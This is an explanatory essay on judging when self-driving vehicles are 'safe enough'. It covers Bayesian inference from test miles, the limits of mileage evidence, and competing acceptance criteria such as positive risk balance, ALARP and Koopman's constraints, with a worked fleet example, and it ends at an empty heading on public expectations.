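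A growing fleet quickly uses up the amount of future operation that its past record supports. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles built for a restricted site run for 24 months without a mishap, or 120 vehicle-months. With 92 percent prior confidence, the owner can be 95 percent confident about five times as much future operation, or 600 vehicle-months. That would last the original five vehicles ten years, but only about ten months if the owner adds ten vehicles every month. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the margin from falling below 15 months.

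The road-vehicle example begins with one test car that drives 10,000 kilometers in its first month. With 80 percent prior confidence, three cars could run in the second month and nine in the third, with at least a 90 percent chance of no mishap each month. Under the flat prior, the chance of a second month without a mishap would be 25 percent. Both calculations use the same record and plan, so the difference comes entirely from what the assessor believed before the car had driven.

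### Where the prior confidence comes from

Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to be very confident that a road vehicle's software is completely free of faults. They instead assume 80 percent confidence that it causes no more than one accident per 100 million kilometers, which is near the average for human drivers if only fatal accidents count. For a short test, the two assumptions have nearly the same effect. But before its first test on a public road, a company has to believe that its car is probably already about as safe as a human driver. The evidence would come from simulation, laboratory tests, closed courses and experience with similar systems. Bishop and colleagues treat how much confidence this evidence justifies as a separate problem.

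Engineers have been badly wrong about this before, even after expensive development and checking. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the control system on the first Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it.

A strong prior also saves less driving than a developer might hope. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the conservative method to self-driving vehicles. According to Bishop and colleagues' summary, the method reduces Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 69 million for an assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the cars are 100 times safer than the target. An assessor that confident has little need for the test, and 69 million miles is still more than a developer can drive before launch.

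*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests adding a simpler safety system that doesn't depend on machine learning as a partial solution. A device that brakes for any fixed obstacle ahead is easier to verify than software that interprets a whole street, so an assessor can justify more confidence in it. The approach suits a mining truck better than a robotaxi, because braking for everything would leave a robotaxi stuck in the city and would not prevent every crash.

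*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk on autonomous systems, criticizes bootstrapping, in which a company uses mishap-free testing to argue that more testing is safe, because it exposes people on the road to undue risk. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), a set of slides, calls driverless "safety testing" itself unsafe. The concern is reasonable because a car that killed someone once in a million miles, about 100 times the human rate, would still have a 95 percent chance of completing 50,000 miles without a death and a 61 percent chance of completing 500,000. The company could pass several stages, expand its fleet each time and discover the problem only when the fleet was large.

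The talk proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead. The company would expand as it confirmed its reasons for thinking the car safe, with mileage as only one source of evidence. Bishop and colleagues' method also needs such reasons before the first mile, and gives poor results without them. The main disagreement is whether a developer can honestly claim enough confidence at the start for the clean miles to build on. For a robotaxi in a busy city, the critic's doubt seems justified unless the company can show in some detail how it arrived at its 80 percent.

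### When the next stage differs from the last

All these calculations assume that the chance of a mishap stays the same from one stage to the next, but each stage removes a safeguard. If a safety driver prevents 99 of every 100 crashes, 50,000 clean supervised miles provide only as much evidence about the software as 500 clean driverless miles. The upper bound on the driverless crash rate then rises from one per 16,700 miles to one per 167. Simulating what would have happened without the driver's interventions can recover much of the lost information, but only to the extent that the simulations are accurate.

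Software updates cause a similar problem. A company that drives 50,000 clean miles a month has 600,000 after a year, enough to support a bound of one event in 200,000 miles. If it also updates the software every month, the current version has driven only 50,000 of those miles, which alone support a bound of only one event in 16,700. California allows routine updates without new supervised miles, so the permit still covers the updated software even when miles driven on earlier versions may not be good evidence of its safety.

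Bishop and colleagues would let a company keep counting the miles driven before a software update if it can show convincingly that the update did not make the car less safe. Any error in the record would then make the car look less safe than it is. Replaying past failures, as Uber did with the Tempe crash, is not enough to show that an update did not reduce safety. Bishop and colleagues also warn that attempts to remove faults from machine-learning systems might make the failure rate fluctuate without clearly falling.

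Evidence also loses value when the surroundings change. A developer might drive 49,000 of its 50,000 miles in dry weather and 1,000 in rain. If no events occur, the bound for driving in rain is only one event in about 330 miles, much weaker than the 50,000-mile total suggests. A small fleet is especially likely to leave such gaps because it can't cover every place in every season.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) offers a way to keep part of the evidence gathered before conditions changed. In its example, a car drives in one city, first in autumn and winter, then in spring and summer. Difficult situations make up 14 percent of the winter driving and 9 percent of the summer driving, so the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. For each season, the assessor also starts out 80 percent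 confident that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000.

After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84 percent confident that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the previous winter raises this to 90 percent. Those winter scenarios add about as much confidence as 120 more summer ones would, and further winter scenarios add less and less. This seems a fair compromise between counting the winter record in full and discarding it. But the example moves from harder conditions to easier ones. Developers usually open the easy streets first and then go on to night, rain and city centers, so an assessor can rarely claim that the new conditions are no worse than the old. The method also assumes that the software stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future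 work.

### Miles that repeat each other

A test mile counts fully as evidence of safety only if it is independent of the miles before it. Bishop and colleagues consider independence a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare, but it is a poor one for a car that keeps driving the same loop. If Uber's half a million miles on its Tempe test route had been independent and free of serious events, they would have supported an upper bound of about one serious event per 170,000 miles. But most of those miles repeated situations the software had already handled.

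Time matters as well as distance. A hundred cars can drive a total of 50,000 miles in one dry week, when they all meet the same weather, roadworks and school holidays. Ten cars that take ten weeks to cover the same distance will probably meet more varied conditions. The formula treats both fleets the same, so it would be sensible to add a minimum number of weeks, or of nights and wet days, to a mileage target.

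*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may not be independent. In some of its calculations for self-driving fleets, confidence can approach certainty only if the record includes some failures, because an unbroken run of successes may mean that the tests resembled one another. A few failures over many millions of miles are a sign that the car has met a variety of situations and usually handles them.

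Engineers also assume independence between parts of the car, which can save a great deal of testing. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assessed a system that lets the driver look away from the road in highway traffic jams. They test the parts to avoid what they call the "approval trap", in which a company builds a car first and then has to prove its safety through driving tests alone.

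In a simplified example, a car has a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar, and brakes if any two of the three detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses nobody, another misses one pedestrian and the last misses two. With a flat prior, their estimated chances of a miss are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, at least two miss the same pedestrian, and the car fails to brake, about once in 90,000 encounters. Showing this by testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops, 100 times as many encounters as the sensor tests used.

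But suppose that one encounter in 1,000 happens in spray so thick that both the camera and the lidar fail. The car then misses at least one pedestrian in 1,000, about 90 times as many as the calculation predicted. Werling and colleagues assume independence only as a first step. In their full framework, they examine how the sensors' failures depend on one another, and this examination has to be thorough because the 100-fold saving relies on it.

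### What a first crash does to the calculation

In the basic version of Bishop and colleagues' method, one mishap destroys all confidence, because it disproves the belief that the system has no dangerous faults. They consider this reasonable early on. If the target is one serious accident in 100 million kilometers, a car that meets it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an accident in its first 100,000 kilometers, so an accident that early is strong evidence that the car misses the target.

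Later the same reaction would be too severe. A car that exactly meets the target has a 10 percent chance of an accident in its first 10 million kilometers and a 50 percent chance in its first 70 million. After one accident, the company can't tell from the count alone whether the car is acceptable and had bad luck, or is ten times too dangerous and had been lucky until then. Bishop and colleagues say their method can't yet handle this middle period. Ordinary statistics become useful only after the fleet has driven far enough to have many accidents, so until then investigators have to learn as much as they can from the details of each one.

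### Estimating severe crashes from minor ones

Minor crashes are common enough to count, so developers would like to use them to estimate the rate of severe ones. Kalra and Paddock give figures for human drivers of 190 reported crashes and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about one death for every 174 crashes. Suppose a driverless fleet has ten crashes in 20 million miles, none of them fatal, which is a rate of 50 crashes per 100 million miles. If one in 174 crashes were fatal, as with human drivers, the fleet's death rate would be about 0.29 per 100 million miles, roughly a quarter of the human rate.

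The weak point is the ratio of deaths to crashes, which comes from human drivers. If one in 40 of the fleet's crashes would be fatal, its death rate is 1.25 per 100 million miles, worse than the human rate even though the cars crash much less often. Ten crashes are too few to distinguish the two ratios, because even at one death in 40 crashes, there is a 78 percent chance that none of the ten would be fatal.

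The ratio could differ for software in either direction. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol is a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes. Software can't get drunk, so it may avoid many of the worst human crashes while still having minor ones in parking lots. But a person who notices a pedestrian late usually brakes at least a little, while software that fails to recognize the pedestrian may not brake at all. A car with that fault could have very few crashes, most of them severe.

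Underreporting distorts the comparison further, because people often don't report small crashes. Adding an estimate of the missing ones raises the human figure from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. If the driverless company counts every bump, the larger figure is the right one to use, and the estimate of the fleet's death rate falls by half. In an early comparison with human drivers, Google's test cars had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles. That was enough for the researchers to say that the cars might have fewer crashes with only property damage, but too few to draw any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

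The inference from minor events to serious harm is safer when engineers know how one leads to the other. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design is inadequate, gives an example that Betschinske and colleagues examine. An automatic emergency brake sometimes activates when nothing is in the way, and the car behind may then hit the braking car. The engineers require such false alarms to be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Since most false alarms don't lead to a collision, this requirement errs on the side of caution by overstating the danger. A complete self-driving car can hurt people in many more ways, and for several of them, such as failing to see a pedestrian, the minor version of the event may not appear in the crash record.

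## What "safe enough" can mean

A developer would need an acceptance criterion to decide whether to go ahead even if it knew exactly how many people its fleet would injure and kill next year. Some criteria compare the machine with human drivers or an older system. Others are based on the cost of making it safer or on a fixed limit on risk. A fleet can easily meet one criterion and fail another.

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) separates global criteria, which apply to all the harm a fleet does, from scenario-based ones, which apply to a single situation, such as a cyclist crossing at a junction. A developer needs data from real operation to confirm that it meets a global criterion, so before launch it can only predict whether it will. It can check scenario-based criteria in simulation and on a track, but it still has to argue that situations nobody thought of won't push total harm over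 the limit.

### Absence of unreasonable risk

Automotive standards usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces the phrase to a chain of definitions in ISO 26262, the standard for failures in a car's electronics. The ISO definition gives no numerical threshold and counts a risk as unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in its context.

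Developers check this criterion separately for each hazard, showing what they have done to reduce the risk. American regulators apply a similar idea when they oversee recalls. They look for a specific dangerous behavior or malfunction, and the manufacturer then has to remedy it.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that this process misses cars that are dangerous for no identifiable reason. He points out that regulators recall cars for specific faults, such as steering wheels that fall off or robotaxis that drive into floodwater, but not just because a model crashes more than others. He imagines a city where every robotaxi drives like an average licensed 18-year-old. Investigators might find no single fault to fix, yet the streets would be more dangerous than they are now,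 because most human drivers are older and safer.

This objection applies more to how recalls work than to the definition, which a regulator can make stricter. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) found in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that the UN and EU have already done so. Under the UN's rules for automated lane keeping and the EU's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. Koopman's fleet of 18-year-olds would probably exceed that level of risk.

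But neither set of rules defines "risk" itself. Nolte and colleagues also warn that many people outside engineering take "safe" to mean free of any risk. A law that used the word that way would leave developers unsure what they had to achieve, or keep their cars off the road.

### Positive risk balance

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed 14 people, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, to draw up ethical rules for self-driving cars. They included a bishop, a philosopher, the head of the national consumer federation and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. Under the second, the state can't justify licensing automated driving unless it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". Under the third, risks that the technology can't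 avoid are no reason to keep it off the road if that balance is positive.

The German car industry in particular has adopted this criterion, according to Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. BMW used it for the traffic-jam system that Werling and colleagues describe. They require the following at each level of injury:

k × (the system's injury rate) < (the human injury rate)

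The safety factor k is greater than 1 and leaves a margin for error. Each level includes everything worse, so the levels are any injury, severe or fatal injury, and death. In the group's illustration, human drivers cause 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, which gives rates of 900, 150 and 10 for the three levels. With a safety factor of 2, the system would have to stay below half of each rate, or 450, 75 and 5.

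*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that people usually state the safety criterion in terms of deaths alone, and recommends adding major injuries, minor injuries and perhaps property damage. Using several levels of severity prevents a developer from offsetting extra deaths with fewer minor injuries.

Before launch, a developer can estimate the system's rates from scenarios. Op den Camp and de Gelder explain that the developer multiplies how often each scenario occurs by the chance of a crash and its expected severity, then adds up the results across the operating domain. BMW leaves out crashes that other people cause and its system can't prevent, so a fair comparison has to leave the same kind of crash out of the human figure. Narrowing the operating domain doesn't necessarily make the criterion easier to meet, because human drivers may also crash less on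 the easier roads.

Koopman and Widen object that a positive balance can hide what they call a risk subsidy. Suppose human drivers in ordinary cars, many of them old, cause 10 deaths in a billion miles. In new cars with automatic emergency braking, human drivers cause 8 and self-driving software causes 9. The software causes fewer deaths than the average driver only because of the automatic braking, and switching it on in a new car would raise the rate from 8 to 9. Comparing the software with people driving equally good cars removes the subsidy, though it makes the human baseline harder to construct. Op den Camp and de Gelder's definition makes this comparison by using a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle as the reference.

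### At least as good as the existing system

French railway engineers use a rule called *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "at least as good overall". A new metro line must be at least as safe overall as a comparable line already in service, so designers can accept more risk in one part of the system if they reduce it in another. France has since extended the principle to automated road transport, and the automotive standard ISO 21448 lists it as one way to justify an acceptance criterion.

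A new system can be compared with an existing machine, which is often easier than comparing it with human drivers. For example, a new driverless metro runs on similar tracks and carries similar crowds to the old one, whose accident record it has to match. Betschinske and colleagues note that a developer can also adopt the established system's acceptance criteria instead of deriving its own from accident statistics.

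The result depends heavily on the choice of reference. A robotaxi might be safer than the city's taxis but more dangerous than its buses. Koopman notes that self-driving cars only as safe as human-driven ones would still be more dangerous per passenger-mile than mass transit. A machine that is the first of its kind has no obvious reference.

Supporters can answer that a regulator can name the reference in advance, and that the rule becomes stricter as technology improves. Once one robotaxi company has a long and good record, later companies would have to match it. That would be good for pedestrians, but it would also protect the first company from competitors, who would face a higher standard than it did when it started.

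### As low as reasonably practicable

Under British safety law, a risk is low enough when the company could not reasonably do more to reduce it. In 1949, in a case about a coal miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Parliament extended a duty of this kind to employers generally in 1974. Engineers call the principle ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable".

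Suppose a warehouse owner could add a sensor to each of its 1,000 robots for $1,500 per robot, and the sensors would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths over the robots' lifetime. The total cost would be $1.5 million, or $15 million per death prevented. If society values preventing a death at $10 million, the sensors would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The British principle would probably still require them, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.

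In its 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, adds numerical limits on one person's chance of dying from an activity in a year.

| Annual risk of death | How the regulator treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Intolerable in all but exceptional cases |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
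| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The regulator wrote these limits as guidelines for industrial hazards, but they also give a sense of how dangerous roads are. About 1,600 people die on British roads each year, or one resident in 43,000, which puts driving in the middle band. About 40,000 die each year on American roads, or one resident in 8,500, a risk above the British limit for the public.

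To check whether it meets the principle, a company lists the further measures it could take, with the cost and benefit of each. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for Britain's transport department, would let manufacturers base their argument that a vehicle is safe on this principle, on a positive risk balance or on the French rule.

The main weakness of the British principle is that the company usually estimates the costs, and it has an interest in finding the next precaution too expensive. Without an upper limit on risk, the principle could also allow a very dangerous machine that nobody knew how to improve cheaply. But it can require further improvement after other criteria have been met. A robotaxi twice as safe as a human driver already has a positive risk balance, but the British principle would still require its maker to fit a cheap sensor that prevented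 more deaths.

### A fixed ceiling on added risk

Railway engineers in Germany developed a limit that doesn't depend on any existing system. The limit, called minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the lowest death rate of any age group. In developed countries that group is children between about 5 and 15, and a European railway standard puts their rate at 2 deaths per 10,000 a year. The engineers assumed that a person might be exposed to about 20 technical systems, so they allowed each new one to add at most a twentieth of that rate, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year.

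A developer can check whether a system stays under the risk ceiling by estimating the deaths it will cause each year and dividing by the number of people exposed. The main objection is that the ceiling doesn't account for the danger of whatever the system replaces. British roads exceed it, with one death a year per 43,000 residents. Self-driving cars that halved this rate to one in 86,000 would save about 800 lives a year but would still exceed the ceiling.

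The ceiling makes more sense for a machine that replaces nothing dangerous. A family that buys a household humanoid takes on a risk it didn't have before, and there is no human baseline for housework to compare it with. But even then the ceiling may be too high. If a million homes with two residents each bought such a robot, the ceiling would allow 20 deaths a year, which might well be enough to end sales.

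European officials have also tried setting a ceiling on deaths per hour of operation. HORIBA MIRA describes two versions of a draft EU rule for automated urban shuttles. The first gave an indicative target of one death in a billion hours, and the second gave one in 10 million. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the first target works out to about 1/300 of the death rate per mile on American roads, and the second to about a third of it.

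HORIBA MIRA took the hundredfold change as a sign that a numerical safety target is hard to set, and argued that a manufacturer can't show at the approval stage that it will meet one. Aviation regulators do set limits per flight hour, but those limits cover failures of aircraft systems, for which there are decades of data, and aircraft operate in surroundings that are much better understood than a street. The EU draft partly allowed for these difficulties by letting manufacturers use other measures that gave equivalent safety. A target can also help engineers design a vehicle even if nobody can prove in advance that they have met it.

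### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer with them than without them. The UN rules for fully automated driving set nearly the same standard for the vehicles, "a competent and careful human driver".

Matching a careful driver is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose such people do a tenth of all driving and crash ten times as often as careful drivers, who do the rest. If careful drivers have 1 crash in a given distance, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9. A robotaxi that matched the average would crash nearly twice as often as a careful driver.

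Manufacturers can check whether a car meets the standard by comparing it with a model of a good driver, as Waymo does in its collision avoidance tests, or by judging the car's behavior. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal to recognize both approaches in the guidance to the UN rules and have each manufacturer explain how it applied the standard.

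Britain favors judging vehicles by how they behave. The government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. British officials have also adapted the framework that driving examiners use for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a higher standard, that of a driver good enough to enter examiner training.

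Nobody has yet defined "safe enough" in numbers for more than a few situations. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe one attempt, in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinions of the driving. Researchers then look for measurable limits that match those opinions. So far they have a proof of concept for following distances on highways. Extending it to every situation and to Europe's different driving cultures would take far more work.

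A car can also drive perfectly for a week in front of an examiner and still have a bad accident record, because some faults occur only once in a million miles. The British government assumes that careful driving will make roads safer, which is likely but not certain. It declined to set a numerical target because early fleets would be too small to show whether they had met it, and it argues that a stricter standard would delay the benefits. The Act requires an annual check on actual results, so the government should eventually find out whether its assumption was right.

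### Koopman's constraints

Koopman argues that none of these criteria is enough alone. In his thought experiment, every car in the United States becomes autonomous tomorrow, and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children in marked school crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights.

This outcome would have a strongly positive risk balance, since it would save 30,000 lives a year. Koopman doesn't expect it to happen, but he thinks almost nobody would accept it if it did. Human drivers killed 7,522 American pedestrians of all ages in 2022, so children who walk to school would be in far more danger than they are now.

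Less extreme cases raise the same problem. If robotaxi passengers never died but pedestrian deaths tripled, there would be about 22,600 deaths a year, a little over half the present total. People who couldn't afford the rides would bear the extra risk. Koopman and Widen also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubts that people would accept a vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians.

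Koopman therefore treats safety as a set of constraints, all of which a vehicle must meet:

- It does no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles, on several measures of harm.
- It drives defensively, avoiding crashes as well as a competent commercial driver would.
- It causes no substantial increase in risk to any identifiable group of road users.
- It has no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall.
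- It obeys the rules of the road, except where a reasonable driver would have good reason not to.
- It does nothing negligent enough to cost a human driver their license.

He also wants companies to follow industry safety standards and avoid making the whole transport system more dangerous. If robotaxis were 10 percent safer per mile but cheap fares led to 20 percent more driving, road deaths would rise by 8 percent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08).

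The method comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it "satisficing". A design has to reach a threshold on every constraint, and doing better on one can't make up for failing another. Once a design meets every threshold, Koopman sees no reason to demand perfection or delay a launch.

Some of these ideas are older than his list. The German commission wanted cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Koopman and Widen note that a 2020 European Commission report on ethics went further and recommended that no category of road user face more danger, even if total harm fell.

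The constraints are also quicker to check than the death rate. A company may need hundreds of millions of miles to learn whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers, but it can find out within days that they run red lights or pass stopped school buses. In the first years, such violations are the best evidence a regulator has, and a regulator that waited for the death rate would have to ignore them.

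### The case for counting lives first

The strict alternative is to launch as soon as the cars would reduce total deaths. Koopman and Widen attribute the best-known version of this view to Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who argued in 2017 for deploying cars that are only 10 percent safer than human drivers. If such cars did all American driving, they would save about 4,000 lives a year, so waiting five years for something better would mean about 20,000 more deaths. The German commission also left room for this view in its sixth rule, under which introducing automated driving may be ethically mandated if it can reduce harm.

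Defenders of this position have a good answer to the crosswalk example. A company whose cars ran red lights in school zones would fix the software or take the cars off the road, so nobody would have to choose between 10,000 dead children and 40,000 dead people of all ages. The example shows that people care who dies and why, but not that they should reject a safer fleet whose remaining faults are hard to fix.

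They can also point out that every constraint leads to some deaths. About 1,100 cyclists die on American roads each year. Suppose self-driving cars halved all road deaths to 20,000 a year but raised cyclist deaths by 10 percent, to about 1,210. A rule against any shift of risk would prevent about 110 cyclist deaths but result in 20,000 more deaths overall. Those deaths would be just as real, even though no one could identify the people the cars would have saved.

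Koopman's version forbids only a "substantive" increase, so it might allow this fleet. But somebody then has to decide whether 10 percent is substantive, and the sensible way to decide is to ask how many more people would die under the stricter answer. Whoever sets the thresholds therefore still has to make the trade-off between groups. Koopman partly agrees, writing that acceptance may begin with cars that save somewhat fewer lives while meeting the other constraints.

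Putting lives first works only if the company knows that its cars will save lives, which is rarely true at launch. A different, more extreme argument is that society should accept extra deaths now so that the technology matures sooner. Koopman and Widen object that this moves risk from future road users to present ones, who gain nothing if the promised improvement never comes.

### One fleet judged by every criterion

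This example assumes a fleet of 20,000 robotaxis in a metropolitan area of 4 million people. Each drives 50,000 miles a year at an average of 20 miles per hour, so the fleet covers a billion miles in 50 million hours each year. Each robotaxi mile replaces one human-driven mile. The example also assumes that everyone knows the true rates of harm, to keep the choice of criterion separate from the problem of evidence.

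| Harm in a year | Human drivers, same miles | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths inside vehicles | 6 | 1 |
| Deaths of pedestrians and cyclists | 4 | 5 |
| All deaths | 10 | 6 |
| Severe injuries and deaths | 150 | 80 |
| All injuries and deaths | 1,200 | 700 |

The robotaxis obey traffic law, but they detect people late on unlit streets and don't slow down to compensate. Thermal cameras would prevent two of the five pedestrian and cyclist deaths each year. A camera costs $3,000 per car and lasts five years, so equipping the fleet would cost $12 million a year, or $6 million per death prevented. One of the five people killed each year comes from a group of 20,000 who work outdoors at night.

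Suppose also that careful and competent drivers would cause five deaths in the same miles, the city's human taxi drivers eight, and an older robotaxi fleet four. Preventing a death is again worth $10 million.

| Criterion | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No recallable defect | Late detection in the dark, with an affordable remedy | Fails |
| Positive risk balance, safety factor 1.5 | 9 against 10 deaths, 120 against 150, 1,050 against 1,200 | Passes |
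| Positive risk balance, safety factor 2 | 12 against 10 deaths, 160 against 150, 1,400 against 1,200 | Fails |
| As good as the city's taxis | 6 against 8 deaths | Passes |
| As good as the older robotaxis | 6 against 4 deaths | Fails |
| As low as reasonably practicable | $6 million to prevent a death worth $10 million | Fails |
| Ceiling of 1 in 100,000, average resident | 1 in about 670,000 | Passes |
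| Ceiling of 1 in 100,000, night workers | 1 in 20,000 | Fails |
| One death in 10 million hours | 6 deaths against 5 | Fails |
| Careful and competent driver, by results | 6 deaths against 5 | Fails |
| Careful and competent driver, by a daytime driving test | No faults seen | Passes |
| Defensive driving | Doesn't slow down on unlit streets | Fails |
| No shift of risk | 5 pedestrian and cyclist deaths against 4 | Fails |
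| Road rules | No violations | Passes |
| Fewer total deaths | 6 against 10 | Passes |

A company could truthfully advertise that its robotaxis cut deaths by 40 percent even though they kill more pedestrians and cyclists. Several results also depend on a choice within the criterion. Whether the fleet has a positive risk balance depends on the safety factor, and the ceiling gives opposite results for the average resident and for people who work outside at night. Under Britain's numerical limits, both groups fall in the middle band, so the fleet's acceptability would depend on whether the company could reasonably do more to reduce the risk.

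In this case it could. With the cameras, deaths would fall to four a year, three of them pedestrians or cyclists. The fleet would match the older robotaxis, do better than careful drivers and no longer shift risk onto people outside vehicles. It might still exceed the ceiling for night workers, and to pass with a safety factor of 2 it would also have to prevent more than 100 other injuries a year. But most of the failures came from one fault, and fixing it would cost much less than the value of the lives saved.

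If no such camera existed, the city could narrow the operating domain by keeping the robotaxis off unlit streets after dark. Human drivers would take over those trips, and the fleet would keep most of its advantage elsewhere. The city would have to choose between the two positions only if that were impossible. Keeping the robotaxis would then mean one more death a year among pedestrians and cyclists and five fewer inside vehicles. Someone who put total lives first would keep them running, while someone who regarded the extra death as a substantial shift of risk would take them off the road.

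## Why there is no agreed threshold

In the example of the city with unlit streets, there is no agreed rule for choosing between the two positions, even though everyone knows the true death rates. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether an early launch makes the software improve faster, and better data could narrow it. Much of the rest is about who may impose a risk on whom, which more test driving can't resolve.

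### Starr's thousandfold difference

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much risk people accept by looking at the risks they already tolerate. He assumed that society had found a nearly ideal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities by trial and error, so accident records would show how much risk people accept for a given benefit. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, summarizes his results. For the same benefit, the public will accept about 1,000 times more risk from a voluntary activity such as skiing than from an involuntary hazard such as food preservatives. Starr also found that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

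A robotaxi exposes its passenger to a risk they chose and the cyclist in the next lane to a risk they did not choose. By Starr's figures, the same car could be safe enough for the passenger and far too dangerous for the cyclist.

The thousandfold figure is less reliable than its fame suggests. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data. His curve for involuntary risks had only four points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no measured benefit, so its position was arbitrary. Without that point, accepted risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit for involuntary activities and the 1.8th power for voluntary ones. These curves cross, so the ratio of accepted voluntary risk to accepted involuntary risk depends on the level of benefit. Doubling the benefit reduces that ratio by a factor of about 18 (2 to the power of 4.2). Otway and Cohen still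 thought that being able to control or avoid a risk matters, and they noted that Starr had properly qualified his numbers.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how much risk would be acceptable. The participants thought most current risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. They did accept more risk from more beneficial activities. Voluntariness also influenced their judgments, but familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe seemed to matter too.

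One civic group can't represent a country, but Slovic and colleagues report similar patterns in other groups. Dread was the best predictor, and the more of it a hazard evokes, the more people want its risk reduced and strictly regulated. Experts' ratings follow the expected number of deaths. Ordinary people mean something broader by "risk". Ignorance doesn't explain the difference, since they can estimate annual deaths reasonably well when asked. An engineer who tells a public meeting that robotaxis cut deaths by 40 percent may therefore not be addressing what most people there want to know.

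### Why one crash can count for so much

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody immediately, and experts expected few if any later cancer deaths, yet it changed the whole American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people treat some accidents as signs of trouble to come, so their reaction depends on more than the number of deaths.

People have reacted similarly to self-driving cars. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) write in *How safe is safe enough?* that about 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, and that none of those deaths received nearly as much attention as Elaine Herzberg's. They cite American Automobile Association polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 percent in October 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018, the month after Herzberg was killed in Tempe.

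A Waymo car collided with a motorcycle on the Old Kent Road in London on June 27, 2026. O'Malley (2026), in an essay on the future of robotaxis in Britain, describes how many people who saw a photograph of the scene online took it as conclusive proof that such cars were dangerous, though one collision is not enough to establish a crash rate. A few social media posts are also too small a sample to measure public opinion.

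A strong reaction to one self-driving car crash is partly reasonable, though. If the software failed to recognize a pedestrian, every car running it may have the same fault, whereas one person's drunk driving doesn't make other drivers more dangerous.

People also judge harm more severely when it comes from something meant to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people awarded more damages to victims of a fire caused by a smoke alarm than to victims of one caused by a refrigerator. In another, participants preferred a vaccine that failed 2 percent of the time to one that failed 1 percent of the time but had a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm, even though the second had a lower combined risk of failure or harm. A company that advertises its cars as lifesavers may therefore face more anger after a death than one that advertises a convenient ride.

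### How much safer people want the cars to be

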